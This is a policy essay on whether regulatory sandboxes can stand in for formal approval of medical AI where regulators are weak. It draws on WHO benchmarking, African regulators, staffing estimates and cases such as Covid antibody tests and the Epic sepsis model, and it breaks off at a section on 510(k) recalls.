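# Regulatory sandboxes for medical AI, and whether they can replace formal approval where regulators are weak

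## What approval of medical AI does, and what a sandbox is

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with developers to test new products under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The UK's financial regulator designed the first one in 2015, for firms with new banking and payment products. Health authorities have since taken up the idea for medical AI, meaning software that finds disease in scans, sorts patients by urgency or advises on treatment. Researchers at the Datasphere Initiative had counted over 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide by February 2025, according to *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

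Medical software normally reaches patients through formal approval, a legal decision by a regulator or a body it authorises that a maker may sell a product for a stated use. The decision comes after someone has checked the evidence. Many countries cannot do this well because their agency lacks the legal powers, staff or data to assess and monitor medical AI by itself. "Weak regulator" here means such an agency. The World Health Organization (WHO) scores national regulators on a maturity scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. The medicines-quality group QUAMED explains in *WHO Global Model Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* that WHO recommends countries starting from an unregulated market build up in steps. They first publish a law and fund an authority, and later add controls such as inspections. Whether a sandbox would let a country skip some of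 those steps depends on what approval achieves.

### When software counts as a medical device

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a useful example because screening programmes already use it and WHO has publicly assessed it. A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, and the software returns a score, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, with a heatmap over the suspicious areas. Programmes can refer people who score above a chosen threshold for further tests, as Malaysia's Ministry of Health describes in *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*. Since 2021 WHO has recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its performance standard, according to EATG's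 *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). People who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before treatment.

Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease. Where tuberculosis is rare, most of the people the software flags may be healthy even when sensitivity and specificity are both high.

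These figures do not reliably hold in other places. Chest X-rays have low specificity, especially where HIV and past tuberculosis are common (Scott et al., 2025), so software that performs well in one country may send far more healthy people for testing in another. Local validation addresses this by measuring accuracy with the patients, equipment and staff of the place where clinics will use the tool. Drift is a change in performance after the test, caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or the software. Even a new X-ray machine may cause it.

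Whether a program is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use, users and patients that the maker declares. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats medical AI as a subset of medical software and intended purpose as a core principle, according to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. Instructions, labelling and promotional claims all count towards the declared purpose, the law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, which concerns AI that takes notes during consultations. The MHRA says only some of these note-taking products are devices. A tool that only transcribes the conversation might share nearly all its code with one that also proposes a diagnosis, but the second has a plainly medical purpose.

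The intended purpose of tuberculosis software can be narrow. WHO's draft specification for makers (2024) covers only products that replace the human reader of the X-ray, and excludes products that assist a reader even if the algorithm is identical. The declared use must also be limited to people aged 15 or older and to digital images, which excludes scanned film. A clinic that runs the software on a ten-year-old or on a scan of an old film is using it outside its intended purpose, and the evidence does not cover that use. If the maker wants to add children, NHS guidance requires the UK equivalent of a licensing body, where one is involved, to review the new purpose. The MHRA warns in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) that a poorly defined purpose impedes both the clinical evidence and later monitoring, since nobody can tell what the product was supposed to do.

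Under this principle, a general chatbot whose maker makes no medical claims can fall outside device law even if doctors consult it every day, and a regulator that waits for the maker to declare a medical purpose may never review it.

### Five jobs of approval

Approval keeps out products that fail, checks the evidence, fixes the permitted use, names who is responsible, and gives the authorities a legal basis for monitoring and withdrawing products. An agency can judge any substitute by how much of each job it does.

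Keeping out products that fail is the most visible of these. In the European Union, a maker has to put a CE mark on a device before selling it, and for most medical software a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) must agree first. Scrutiny increases with the risk class, from I through IIa and IIb to III. Compulsory approval matters to a small ministry because it keeps products off the market until they have been assessed and approved. Without it, anyone may sell tuberculosis software, and the ministry has to find out for itself which products fail.

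Checking evidence means that someone other than the maker reads it and has the power to demand more. Under WHO's draft, for example, the maker must list every software version used in its studies, explain what changed and why, and justify relying on any result from an earlier version. Without that list, a company could run its trial on one version and sell another. WHO also asks for analyses of hazards and cybersecurity and proof of a working quality system, none of which an accuracy study would reveal.

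Even a thorough assessment like WHO's covers only whether the software detects tuberculosis as it should, and leaves health ministries to judge whether using the software improves care. The software also cannot detect other lung diseases, a drawback that WHO acknowledges in its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. A programme that replaces its radiologist with a product that passed every test may therefore miss a tumour that the radiologist would have seen.

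When a regulator fixes the permitted use, the use declared by the maker becomes a limit. Once the approved use for the tuberculosis software is "people aged 15 and over", the regulator can object to a sales brochure that shows a child. Without an approved text, a ministry that thinks a use is unwise has little ground for calling it unlawful.

Naming who is responsible gives patients and ministries someone to pursue. In the UK the legal manufacturer must design, test and monitor the product, as the MHRA sets out in *Crafting an intended purpose*, and EU law also puts the main burden on the manufacturer. Li, Williams and colleagues (2023) object in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that different people are responsible for different steps in an AI tool's life, so naming one party is not enough. The objection is fair, but it supports naming more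 parties. A ministry that has bought software from a reseller, with no legal manufacturer on record, is much worse off than one with a single party to pursue.

The last job of approval is post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about a product in use and acting on it. Makers who apply to WHO must submit their record of incidents and recalls. WHO audits them afterwards and removes products that no longer meet the specification from its list. For AI, the hard part is updates. Regulators assess a particular version, and Li and colleagues argue that this is one reason makers have kept diagnostic AI fixed after approval instead of letting it learn continuously from new data. One remedy is a change control plan, agreed in advance, that specifies which updates a maker may release without a new review. Japan introduced such plans for medical AI in 2020.

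Approval is imperfect even in strong systems. Li and colleagues criticise the EU rules for concentrating on physical harm to the individual and paying much less attention to harm across a population, such as bias from unrepresentative training data, which may come to light only decades later. A sandbox therefore does not have to beat an ideal regulator, but it does have to be compared on all five jobs, since a scheme can do well on evidence and do nothing about withdrawal.

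### Where the sandbox came from

Health ministries are borrowing the idea of a sandbox from finance, where it was modelled on clinical trials. In March 2015, the British government's chief scientific adviser published *FinTech Futures*, a report on financial technology. It suggested that regulators and firms could learn from the structure of a Phase III trial, the large study that usually precedes a medicine's approval, and set up monitored "sandboxes" where innovators could experiment in virtual environments or with real people.

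The government passed the task to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), published that November, describes a sandbox as a "safe space" where businesses can test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. A firm without a licence could get a restricted authorisation that allowed only testing, and could later apply to have the restrictions lifted. A firm that already had a licence could get individual guidance on the rules, a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, or a waiver of a particular rule. The letters did not shield a firm from claims by its customers, and the FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law.

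The FCA also stated that restricted authorisation would not become an alternative route for all firms. It added its sandbox to a working licensing system that already had staff, enforcement powers and a compensation scheme, and a company that finished its test still needed full permission to trade at scale. The FCA never proposed a sandbox for countries without such a system.

In the first year of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied and 41 reached testing, according to the UK government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). Most of the benefits it lists are to firms, which get to market faster and more cheaply and have easier access to finance. It also credits the FCA with building consumer safeguards into new products, but gives no figures on whether customers came to less harm, which is the first thing a medical regulator would ask.

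### Must a sandbox relax the rules?

Official definitions differ on whether a sandbox must involve a regulatory waiver. The World Bank's *Regulatory Sandboxes for Digital Health* defines a sandbox as a "controlled, time-bound, live testing environment" in which the regulator may grant waivers. It also quotes a 2020 OECD definition of a sandbox as "a limited form of regulatory waiver or flexibility for firms". The OECD's later *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) says only that a sandbox "typically" involves a temporary waiver or flexibility, and an OECD article on AI sandboxes says that no definition is universally accepted. The World Bank brief is not quite consistent, since elsewhere it lists waivers and flexibility among the features that sandboxes share.

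The difference matters in practice where regulators are weak. The OECD's 2020 wording involves waiving existing rules, so a country with no law on medical software could hardly run a sandbox under it. Under the World Bank's wording it could, and the sandbox would add rules where there were none, though the Bank requires a law, decree or other administrative act that creates the scheme and gives its supervisor authority.

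The broader definition also fits what health regulators do. The UK's AI Airlock, which the MHRA has run since 2024, advises makers but does not give them permission to sell. The British innovation foundation Nesta would class the Airlock as an advisory approach, where the regulator helps innovators fit their products to existing rules. Nesta's classification, which the World Bank reproduces, also includes an adaptive approach, where the regulator changes the rules if the product justifies it, and an anticipatory approach, where the regulator studies an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate it.

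### What a sandbox is not

Programmers use "sandbox" for an isolated copy of a live system where they can test code without damaging the original. A company can run its tuberculosis software there on thousands of stored X-rays, with no regulator watching and no patient affected. The FCA's plan included a similar "virtual sandbox" for testing on shared data, which the FCA wanted industry to build. A data platform of this kind can be part of a regulatory sandbox, but on its own it is a tool for developers.

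A clinical trial tests a product on people to find out whether it is safe and works. It has a protocol and, in properly run research, independent ethical review and the consent of participants. A sandbox is an arrangement with a regulator, who also wants to learn whether the rules suit the product. The two can overlap, since a regulator may well require a trial inside its sandbox. The danger is in treating the sandbox label as a substitute for the trial's protections. The FCA considered requiring informed consent for every test, "as in clinical trials", but preferred to settle safeguards case by case and left open testing on customers who did not know about it. It made that choice for financial products, and the choice should not carry over to hospitals by default.

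An ordinary pilot needs no regulator. For example, a hospital group might install the software in five clinics for six months to see whether staff use it and queues get shorter, then decide whether to buy it. Living labs and testbeds are similar. According to the OECD, sandboxes differ because regulators usually lead them and link them to regulatory supervision.

Conditional approval is the arrangement most similar to a sandbox and the one most often confused with it. It is permission to sell or use a product before the evidence is complete, on condition that the maker supplies the rest by a deadline. In a sandbox, any permission covers only the test and ends with it. The FCA's restricted authorisation was near the border between the two, because a firm could have its restrictions lifted without applying again.

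Under reliance, a regulator bases its decision on another regulator's assessment, without new testing, and remains responsible for the result. Buyers and regulators can also rely on WHO prequalification, in which WHO assesses products and lists those that pass. In 2026, WHO opened the scheme to tuberculosis X-ray software as a pilot, as it announced in *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. For this kind of AI, a ministry may soon be able to use WHO's list instead of running its own sandbox.

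### Three meanings of "replace"

People who propose replacing approval with a sandbox may mean that completing the sandbox should give a company the same legal permission. The maker of the tuberculosis software could then sell the software nationwide after completing the test, without any further decision. A legislature can write this into law, however good or bad the test is.

The proposal may instead be that by the end of the sandbox, the regulator knows as much as it would have learned from an approval file. It could know more on some points, because it has watched the software read X-rays from machines in its own clinics. But it would learn almost nothing from a few months in clinics about other matters, such as cybersecurity or the maker's quality system.

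Or the claim may be that a sandbox gives authorities as much control afterwards as approval does, with a responsible company on record and the power to order a fix or a withdrawal. The time limit that defines a sandbox weakens this claim. For example, software might do well for six months in ten clinics, which then keep using it after the agreement expires because it is already installed. If the maker releases an update a year later that misses more cases, it has no duty to tell the regulator, and the regulator has no power to make it stop, unless some other law or contract has replaced the sandbox agreement.

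## Checking what the agency can do and what a sandbox would demand

Before opening a sandbox, a ministry needs to know what powers and staff its agency will still have when the agreement expires. WHO has a method for assessing this.

### How WHO scores a regulator

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool divides a regulator's work into functions, such as registration and inspection, and sets detailed requirements for each. The regulator's maturity level depends on how well it meets them. At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist, and at level 2, the system does part of the essential work. Level 3 is a stable system, which most countries aim for, and level 4 is an advanced system that keeps improving.

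An agency can score itself, with or without WHO's help, or WHO can lead a team of international experts in a formal assessment. In October 2025, WHO took Namibia's medicines council through a self-assessment in only five days. Much of an assessment's value is in its list of gaps, which the agency turns into a development plan that its government and donors can fund.

WHO published a separate version of the tool for medical devices in December 2024. It has 250 requirements, each tied to a maturity level (Sillo, 2025, *WHO Regulatory Updates*).

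| Function | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall regulatory system | 18 | 27 | 23 | 68 |
| Post-market surveillance | 20 | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Registration and marketing authorisation | 10 | 22 | 3 | 35 |
| Oversight of clinical trials | 11 | 15 | 3 | 29 |
| Laboratory testing | 5 | 17 | 7 | 29 |
| Inspection | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Licensing of establishments | 5 | 12 | 2 | 19 |
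| Total | 75 | 121 | 54 | 250 |

An agency aiming for level 3 has to meet the requirements for levels 1 and 2 as well, 196 in total. Post-market surveillance has more of the basic requirements than any other function, so WHO expects even a young device regulator to hear about faulty products and act on them. A one-year sandbox contributes little to that unless the reporting system continues after the test ends.

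The tool covers every kind of device from thermometers to surgical instruments, so an agency could do well on it without employing anyone who can judge an AI product. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko, 2025) proposes an annex on what a regulator needs, especially for monitoring, before it relies on a WHO assessment of medical AI. In the meantime, a ministry can also ask who on the staff can tell whether a maker's test patients resemble local ones, whether the agency could find out which version of the tuberculosis software each clinic is running, and when it last ordered a device off the market and how long that took. I would put most weight on the question about withdrawals, because an agency that has never managed to withdraw a faulty glucose meter is unlikely to manage to withdraw faulty software.

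### Medicines are well ahead of devices

In mid-2025, eight African agencies were at level 3 for medicines or vaccines: those of Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa (for vaccines), Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Ethiopia became the ninth later that year. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, according to *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a WHO release reposted on WebWire.

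WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, WHO had benchmarked 19 countries at level 3 or 4 for medicines or vaccines. Adding the countries whose regulators WHO lists as trusted authorities, some of them provisionally, brings the total to 62. Kazakhstan, which WHO recognised in April 2026, and Mozambique have since joined the benchmarked group. WHO has 194 member states, so about two-thirds have either fallen short or never had a formal assessment. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, who worked on the benchmarking tool at WHO, wrote in 2020 that most of the world's regulators were still struggling to reach a stable system, and that remains true.

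Device regulation is much further behind. In December 2025, Mateen and colleagues reported that no agency in sub-Saharan Africa had reached level 3 for devices, and that only Ghana's was systematically reviewing medical AI. The paper lists Ghana's agency among its authors' affiliations, so the claim about Ghana comes from people who know the agency's work well but have an interest in it.

In March 2026 WHO announced that Singapore had become the first country at level 4 for devices. In July it published a transitional list of 12 device authorities that others may consider relying on. The European network counts as one of the 12, and none is African. WHO based the list on its own earlier recognitions and on membership of the committee that runs an international forum of device regulators, so an agency's absence from the list is weak evidence about its quality. WHO's August recognitions of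 Mozambique and South Africa did not cover devices.

Part of the gap comes from a delay in measurement. WHO has supported regulators through a capacity-building programme since 1996, yet in 2014 the World Health Assembly still named devices among the least developed areas of regulation, according to WHO's policy on listed authorities. The device tool is only two years old. Sillo reports a formal device assessment of Nigeria in November 2024, and Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, reports one of Singapore in February 2026. Senegal and Bhutan had only reached assisted self-assessment. Many device regulators have no official score, and some may be better than the count suggests. Senegal's case is still a warning to ministries, because it had to start again with devices despite its level 3 for medicines.

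### Ghana and Kenya

Ghana has the best starting position in the region for medical AI, but its Food and Drugs Authority gets its powers over devices from the Public Health Act of 2012. That law predates most of the medical AI now on sale, so the authority must apply general device provisions to problems such as software that changes every few months. Guidance can fill the gaps while makers cooperate, but if a maker refuses to report an update, the authority needs a legal reporting requirement it can enforce.

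The Food and Drugs Authority also shares oversight with a separate agency that licenses hospitals and clinics and a commission that oversees personal data. If a clinic runs the tuberculosis software on young children, the authority can take the matter up with the maker, but another agency controls the clinic's licence. Foreign software makers are harder to regulate than foreign makers of physical devices, because software that runs on a foreign server never passes through a port where inspectors could stop it.

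Kenya is not among the ten African countries at level 3, and its mandates overlap more. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board works under a much-amended 1950s statute written for medicines and the people who sell them. The board that regulates laboratory staff has also had a role in checking diagnostic tests. Later laws added a data protection commissioner in 2019 and a Digital Health Agency in 2023. Software that reads blood slides could plausibly concern all four. Each may wait for another to act, and a maker that gets an unwelcome answer from one can try the next. The Health Act of 2017 called for a single regulator of health products and technologies, which suggests Parliament saw the problem.

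An agency can apply only as much of a law as its budget allows. Ghana's authority also regulates food and cosmetics, and Kenya's board also oversees pharmacists and their shops, so the staff who could work on medical AI are also needed for contaminated food and fake medicines. WHO acknowledges in its annual report that many countries still lack the capacity to invest in regulation. Outside help is shrinking too, since the WHO department that supports regulators lost 35 experienced staff in 2025.

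A sandbox could temporarily ease the overlap between regulators if a decree names one lead body and includes the others. If an agency opens a sandbox alone, its promises do not bind the data commissioner or whoever licenses the clinics.

### The World Bank's twelve steps

The World Bank advises authorities to assess four things before they start a sandbox: the existing law, the regulator's capacity and resources, the maturity of the market, and wider market conditions such as competition. Its brief then sets out twelve steps. It names institutions for some of them but doesn't give staff numbers, and most of the skills in the table's last column are inferred from the work each step involves.

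| Step | What has to happen | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a leader | Name the body in charge, usually the health ministry | Senior officials who can commit other ministries |
| 2. Choose the problem | Start from national health priorities and pick technologies whose regulation is unclear | Health planners, clinicians |
| 3. Map the rules | Find the laws that apply, and pass a law or decree that creates the sandbox | Lawyers, data protection staff |
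| 4. Name the participants | Identify the supervisor, the evaluators and the other agencies | A coordinator |
| 5. Train them | Teach every participating body about the products and their risks | Technical experts, people who have run a sandbox |
| 6. Form working groups | Give the agencies a place to settle conflicts | Staff time from each agency |
| 7. Write a risk model | List possible harms and the response to each | Clinicians, statisticians, security specialists |
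| 8. Set entry criteria | Ask for novelty, readiness, benefit, regulatory interest and funding | Device assessors |
| 9. Design the test | Fix its length, limits, data reporting and exits | Assessors, a statistician, a lawyer |
| 10. Consult the public | Publish the plan and answer comments | Policy staff |
| 11. Launch | Take applications, select products and supervise them | Assessors, throughout the test |
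| 12. Evaluate | Publish a report on each product and on the whole scheme | Evaluators, preferably people who did not run the tests |

Ten of the twelve steps come before the first application, so a ministry that budgets only for supervision will run short early. This order also lets the ministry stop at several points. The Bank tells leaders to be ready to abandon the plan if no eligible innovators come forward. It also offers a simulation exercise in which staff rehearse applications, incidents and exits on case studies, so a first-time regulator can make mistakes that would do far more damage in a test on patients.

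The Bank advises against setting up a sandbox until the regulator knows what each possible outcome would mean in law. A country with no device law cannot meet this condition by promising to license successful products, because it has no licence to give. It has to create one or settle for another exit from the sandbox, such as a ministry purchase contract with conditions.

A sandbox supplements an existing regulatory system and, if anything, increases the need for supervision. The Bank says that running one without enough resources and skills can seriously endanger consumers and expose the regulator to legal and financial risk. A sandbox does not ease the burden on an agency that cannot monitor ordinary devices, because it adds unfamiliar products that need closer monitoring.

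### What financial regulators spent

Most of the evidence on cost comes from finance. The World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people, surveyed regulators who had run sandboxes and similar schemes. Costs ranged from US$25,000 to US$1 million. Policymakers tended to underestimate the resources required when planning the schemes, and respondents saw the demand on resources as a major weakness. The Bank thinks sandboxes in health are unlikely to cost less, because the sector is so complex.

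The survey found two common ways to staff a sandbox. Some regulators set up a dedicated unit, which can be large. Others used a hub-and-spoke model, where a small central team draws on experts in other departments and agencies. A ministry with few specialists will probably have to choose the second. It should get written commitments for the experts' time, because experts on loan tend to return to their regular jobs when work piles up.

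The Bank also mentions outsourcing the whole operation to a firm, which looks attractive to an agency without staff. The same brief cites a study by Brazil's data protection agency that warns outsourcing could leak sensitive data and suggests limiting or banning it. A health sandbox uses patients' records, so I find the Brazilian advice more persuasive. A firm can prepare test plans or analyse results, but a public official should decide whether to stop a test.

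CGAP's technical guide on building a sandbox includes a template for a feasibility assessment. According to the guide, drawing up a framework document and announcing a sandbox is the easy part, and success depends on first carefully examining the law, the market, the politics and the regulator's own capacity. A minister who wants an announcement may be tempted to make it before this assessment is done.

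### A worked example with five assessors

An agency with five device assessors, each working 200 days a year after leave and training, has 1,000 assessor-days. If ordinary registrations, recalls and inspections take 800 of them, 200 are left. The World Bank gives no staff hours, so the figures below are assumptions, which any agency can replace with its own. They cover a 12-month test, within the 3 to 36 months that CGAP reports for financial sandboxes. They also assume four applicants for each place, which is close to the ratio in the first year of the British financial sandbox.

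| Task | Assumed effort | Days for one tool | Days for three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, working groups, consultation, templates | Once | 120 | 120 |
| Screening applications | 3 days each, four applicants per place | 12 | 36 |
| Agreeing the test plan | 15 days per tool | 15 | 45 |
| Supervising the test | 3 days a month per tool | 36 | 108 |
| Investigating incidents | One per tool, 10 days each | 10 | 30 |
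| Exit decision and report | 12 days per tool | 12 | 36 |
| Total | | 205 | 375 |

One tool would take slightly more than the agency's spare time in the first year. Three would take nearly twice the time it has, and the missing 175 days would have to come out of ordinary device work, so the queue for products such as infusion pumps and surgical gloves would grow. If ordinary work took only 700 days, the agency would have the 255 days needed to run three tools, but only if it had done the 120 days of preparation the year before.

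The total also doesn't show a bottleneck, which arises because assessors have different skills. If only one of the five can read a software validation study, that person must handle all the test plans, supervision, incidents and exits. For three tools, this would take 219 days, more than a full working year. The sandbox would stop if that person resigned, and they would have better-paid options elsewhere.

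The example also casts doubt on the low end of the survey's cost range. Over 375 days, US$25,000 comes to about US$13,000 per staff-year, with nothing left for legal advice, data systems or travel to clinics. A sandbox this cheap was probably either very small or supported by salaries left out of the total.

If checking another regulator's assessment of a device takes ten days, the agency could use the 375 days to check assessments of more than 35 products instead. The sandbox is worth the time only for testing what a foreign assessment cannot cover, such as how software performs on local X-ray machines.

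### Sharing staff across borders

A small agency does not have to find all these skills alone. The African Medicines Agency, which the African Union set up in 2019 to coordinate regulation across the continent, launched much of its operating structure in Kigali in October 2026. allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026) reports seven expert committees, including one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies. The committees are to supply scientific assessments that national agencies can use, but each country remains responsible for its own decisions.

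There is some evidence that joint work is faster. In the East African Community, the median time for a joint assessment of a medicine fell from 553 calendar days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. This compares one scheme over time, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The figures are also for medicines, whose files are much the same in every country. Much of the work of assessing an AI tool is finding out how it behaves in particular clinics, which a joint committee cannot do from a file.

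The agency also opened two hubs, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026). The Capacity Strengthening Hub will look for skills gaps and arrange training, mentoring and professional attachments, drawing particularly on agencies at level 3. Those agencies reached that level for regulating medicines or vaccines, so at first the hub will have few people to lend who have assessed medical AI, and Ghana's staff may be in heavy demand. The Regulatory Innovation and Manufacturing Readiness Hub will give developers early scientific advice on what regulators require. Once it also covers software, a ministry that mainly wants to advise local start-ups may not need a national sandbox.

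HealthAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health, runs a network for governments regulating medical AI. By January 2026 it listed nine member countries: the UK, Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia (which also runs its own health sandbox), Peru and the Philippines. Zambia was the only African member. A new member gets an assessment of its rules and skills, a workshop in the country, an implementation plan and then training. Members also share a directory of locally validated tools and an early warning system for adverse events.

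The warning system could be the most useful part for a weak regulator, which might learn from Brazil or India that a product is failing before its own clinics notice. But it depends on members detecting and reporting failures, and several joined through a health ministry or research institute, which may not receive hospitals' incident reports. HealthAI also reviews a country's "regulatory readiness" before admitting it, which could delay the countries that most need help. HealthAI's account of the benefits is promotional and includes no results.

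WHO is also building a free global collection of the safety notices that manufacturers and regulators issue about devices, using software that already scans news and official sites. Sillo notes that emerging regulators could then rely on a notice that another regulator has reviewed. Many regulators publish notices as PDFs, which the software has trouble reading.

Pooling can supply expertise and warnings, and WHO prequalification can take over much of the file review, but no outside body can order a Kenyan clinic to switch off a program. That power has to exist in national law, and an official has to be responsible for using it.

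### Minimum conditions for opening a sandbox

The conditions below combine the World Bank's advice with the staffing calculation above. A ministry that fails any of the first three should not allow a tool to be used on patients, however good the tool looks, and would do better to spend the same staff days on law and reporting systems.

- **Authority.** A law or decree creates the sandbox, names its supervisor and lets that supervisor stop a test the same day.
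- **Exits.** The ministry has written down what happens in law if a product succeeds, fails or needs more time, including who removes it from clinics.
- **Staff.** The agency has counted the days as in the example, found them without stripping ordinary device work, and has at least two people who can judge AI evidence. One of them may be on loan, under a signed agreement.
- **Partners.** The bodies responsible for data protection and for licensing clinics have agreed in writing who acts on what.
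- **Money.** Funds cover preparation, the full test and the evaluation. Developers may share the cost, but the supervisor's salary should not depend on them.
- **Demand.** At least one developer has a working product that addresses a national health priority, and can pay for its part of the test.
- **Limits.** The plan caps the number of clinics and patients and the length of the test, and says who compensates a patient who comes to harm.
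- **Reporting.** Clinic staff know where to send a problem, and the agency has shown with an ordinary device that a report gets an answer.

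## Weighing the harm of unassessed tools against the harm of delay

A ministry that cannot meet these conditions still has to answer the companies and donors who offer it medical AI. It can err by admitting a tool that harms patients or by refusing one that would have helped them. Most measured cases come from the United States, where outsiders can search the regulator's records.

### Antibody tests without authorisation

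A Covid antibody test shows whether someone has probably had the infection in the past, but it cannot reliably show whether they have it now. On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell these tests without an emergency use authorisation, which it can grant quickly in a crisis on less evidence than full approval requires. A maker had to validate its own test, notify the agency and state in the test reports that the FDA had not reviewed it. Only laboratories certified for complex testing were supposed to use the tests. The agency wanted its reviewers to concentrate on tests for current infection, and it expected antibody tests to be used mainly for research on how far the virus had spread.

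By the end of April companies had 164 of these antibody tests on the market, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy and gave commercial makers ten business days to apply with their data. It had authorised 12 antibody tests by then, according to *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by the FDA officials Shah and Shuren. The National Cancer Institute meanwhile began checking products against stored blood samples. Two-thirds of the applications for the tests it evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

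The safeguards failed partly because buyers misread them. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) argues that the FDA gave unvalidated tests undeserved legitimacy by listing on its website the products that makers had notified it about. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%. Experienced public buyers in Spain, Slovakia and Denmark also bought large numbers of poor tests.

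Even a decent test gives many false positives when few people have had the disease. Suppose 5% of a city has had Covid and 1,000 residents take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the minimum the FDA set in May. Of the 50 who had the infection, 45 test positive. Of the 950 who did not, about 48 also test positive, so slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong. At Laredo's specificity, 760 of the 950 would test positive. Many people wanted the test so they could return to normal life, and some would have dropped their precautions because of a false result.

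By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert. West and colleagues point out that there was no recall of tests already sold. In an editorial excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, called the March policy flawed. They wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell the tests without review.

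The same months also provide the best evidence of the harm of delay. The first test for current infection, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was unusable in many laboratories for weeks, and the FDA had authorised no other. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it reviewed them. When it later analysed 125 applications from laboratories, it found design or validation problems in 82. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes this decision as a calculated trade of quality for speed, and says its effect on public health remains unclear.

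The FDA relaxed its rules twice within three weeks, and about two-thirds of the products it later examined in each group had problems. The first relaxation is much easier to defend, because doctors needed to know who was infectious and had no alternative. The second covered antibody tests, whose results rarely changed a patient's treatment, so waiting six weeks for a review would have done patients little harm.

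### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of a sepsis model, covering 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model also raised alerts on 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. About 840 of those involved sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one who had it.

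Epic had reported much better results, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

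Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified cases by billing codes, which he thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so to some extent it was predicting sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspected it. This would make the model look more accurate without helping anyone.

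The number of patients this harmed is unknown. Doctors and nurses kept looking for sepsis themselves, so patients the model missed may have received the same care as before. The more likely harms are wasted time, ignored alerts and false reassurance when no alert appeared. These are hard to notice on the ward, and the Michigan study came three years after the model's release.

Epic released a revised version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so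 a hospital that used another's threshold could get very different results. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Recalls after a light review

A regulator's clearance might not have prevented all this. Almost all AI devices in the US reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require a prospective test on patients.

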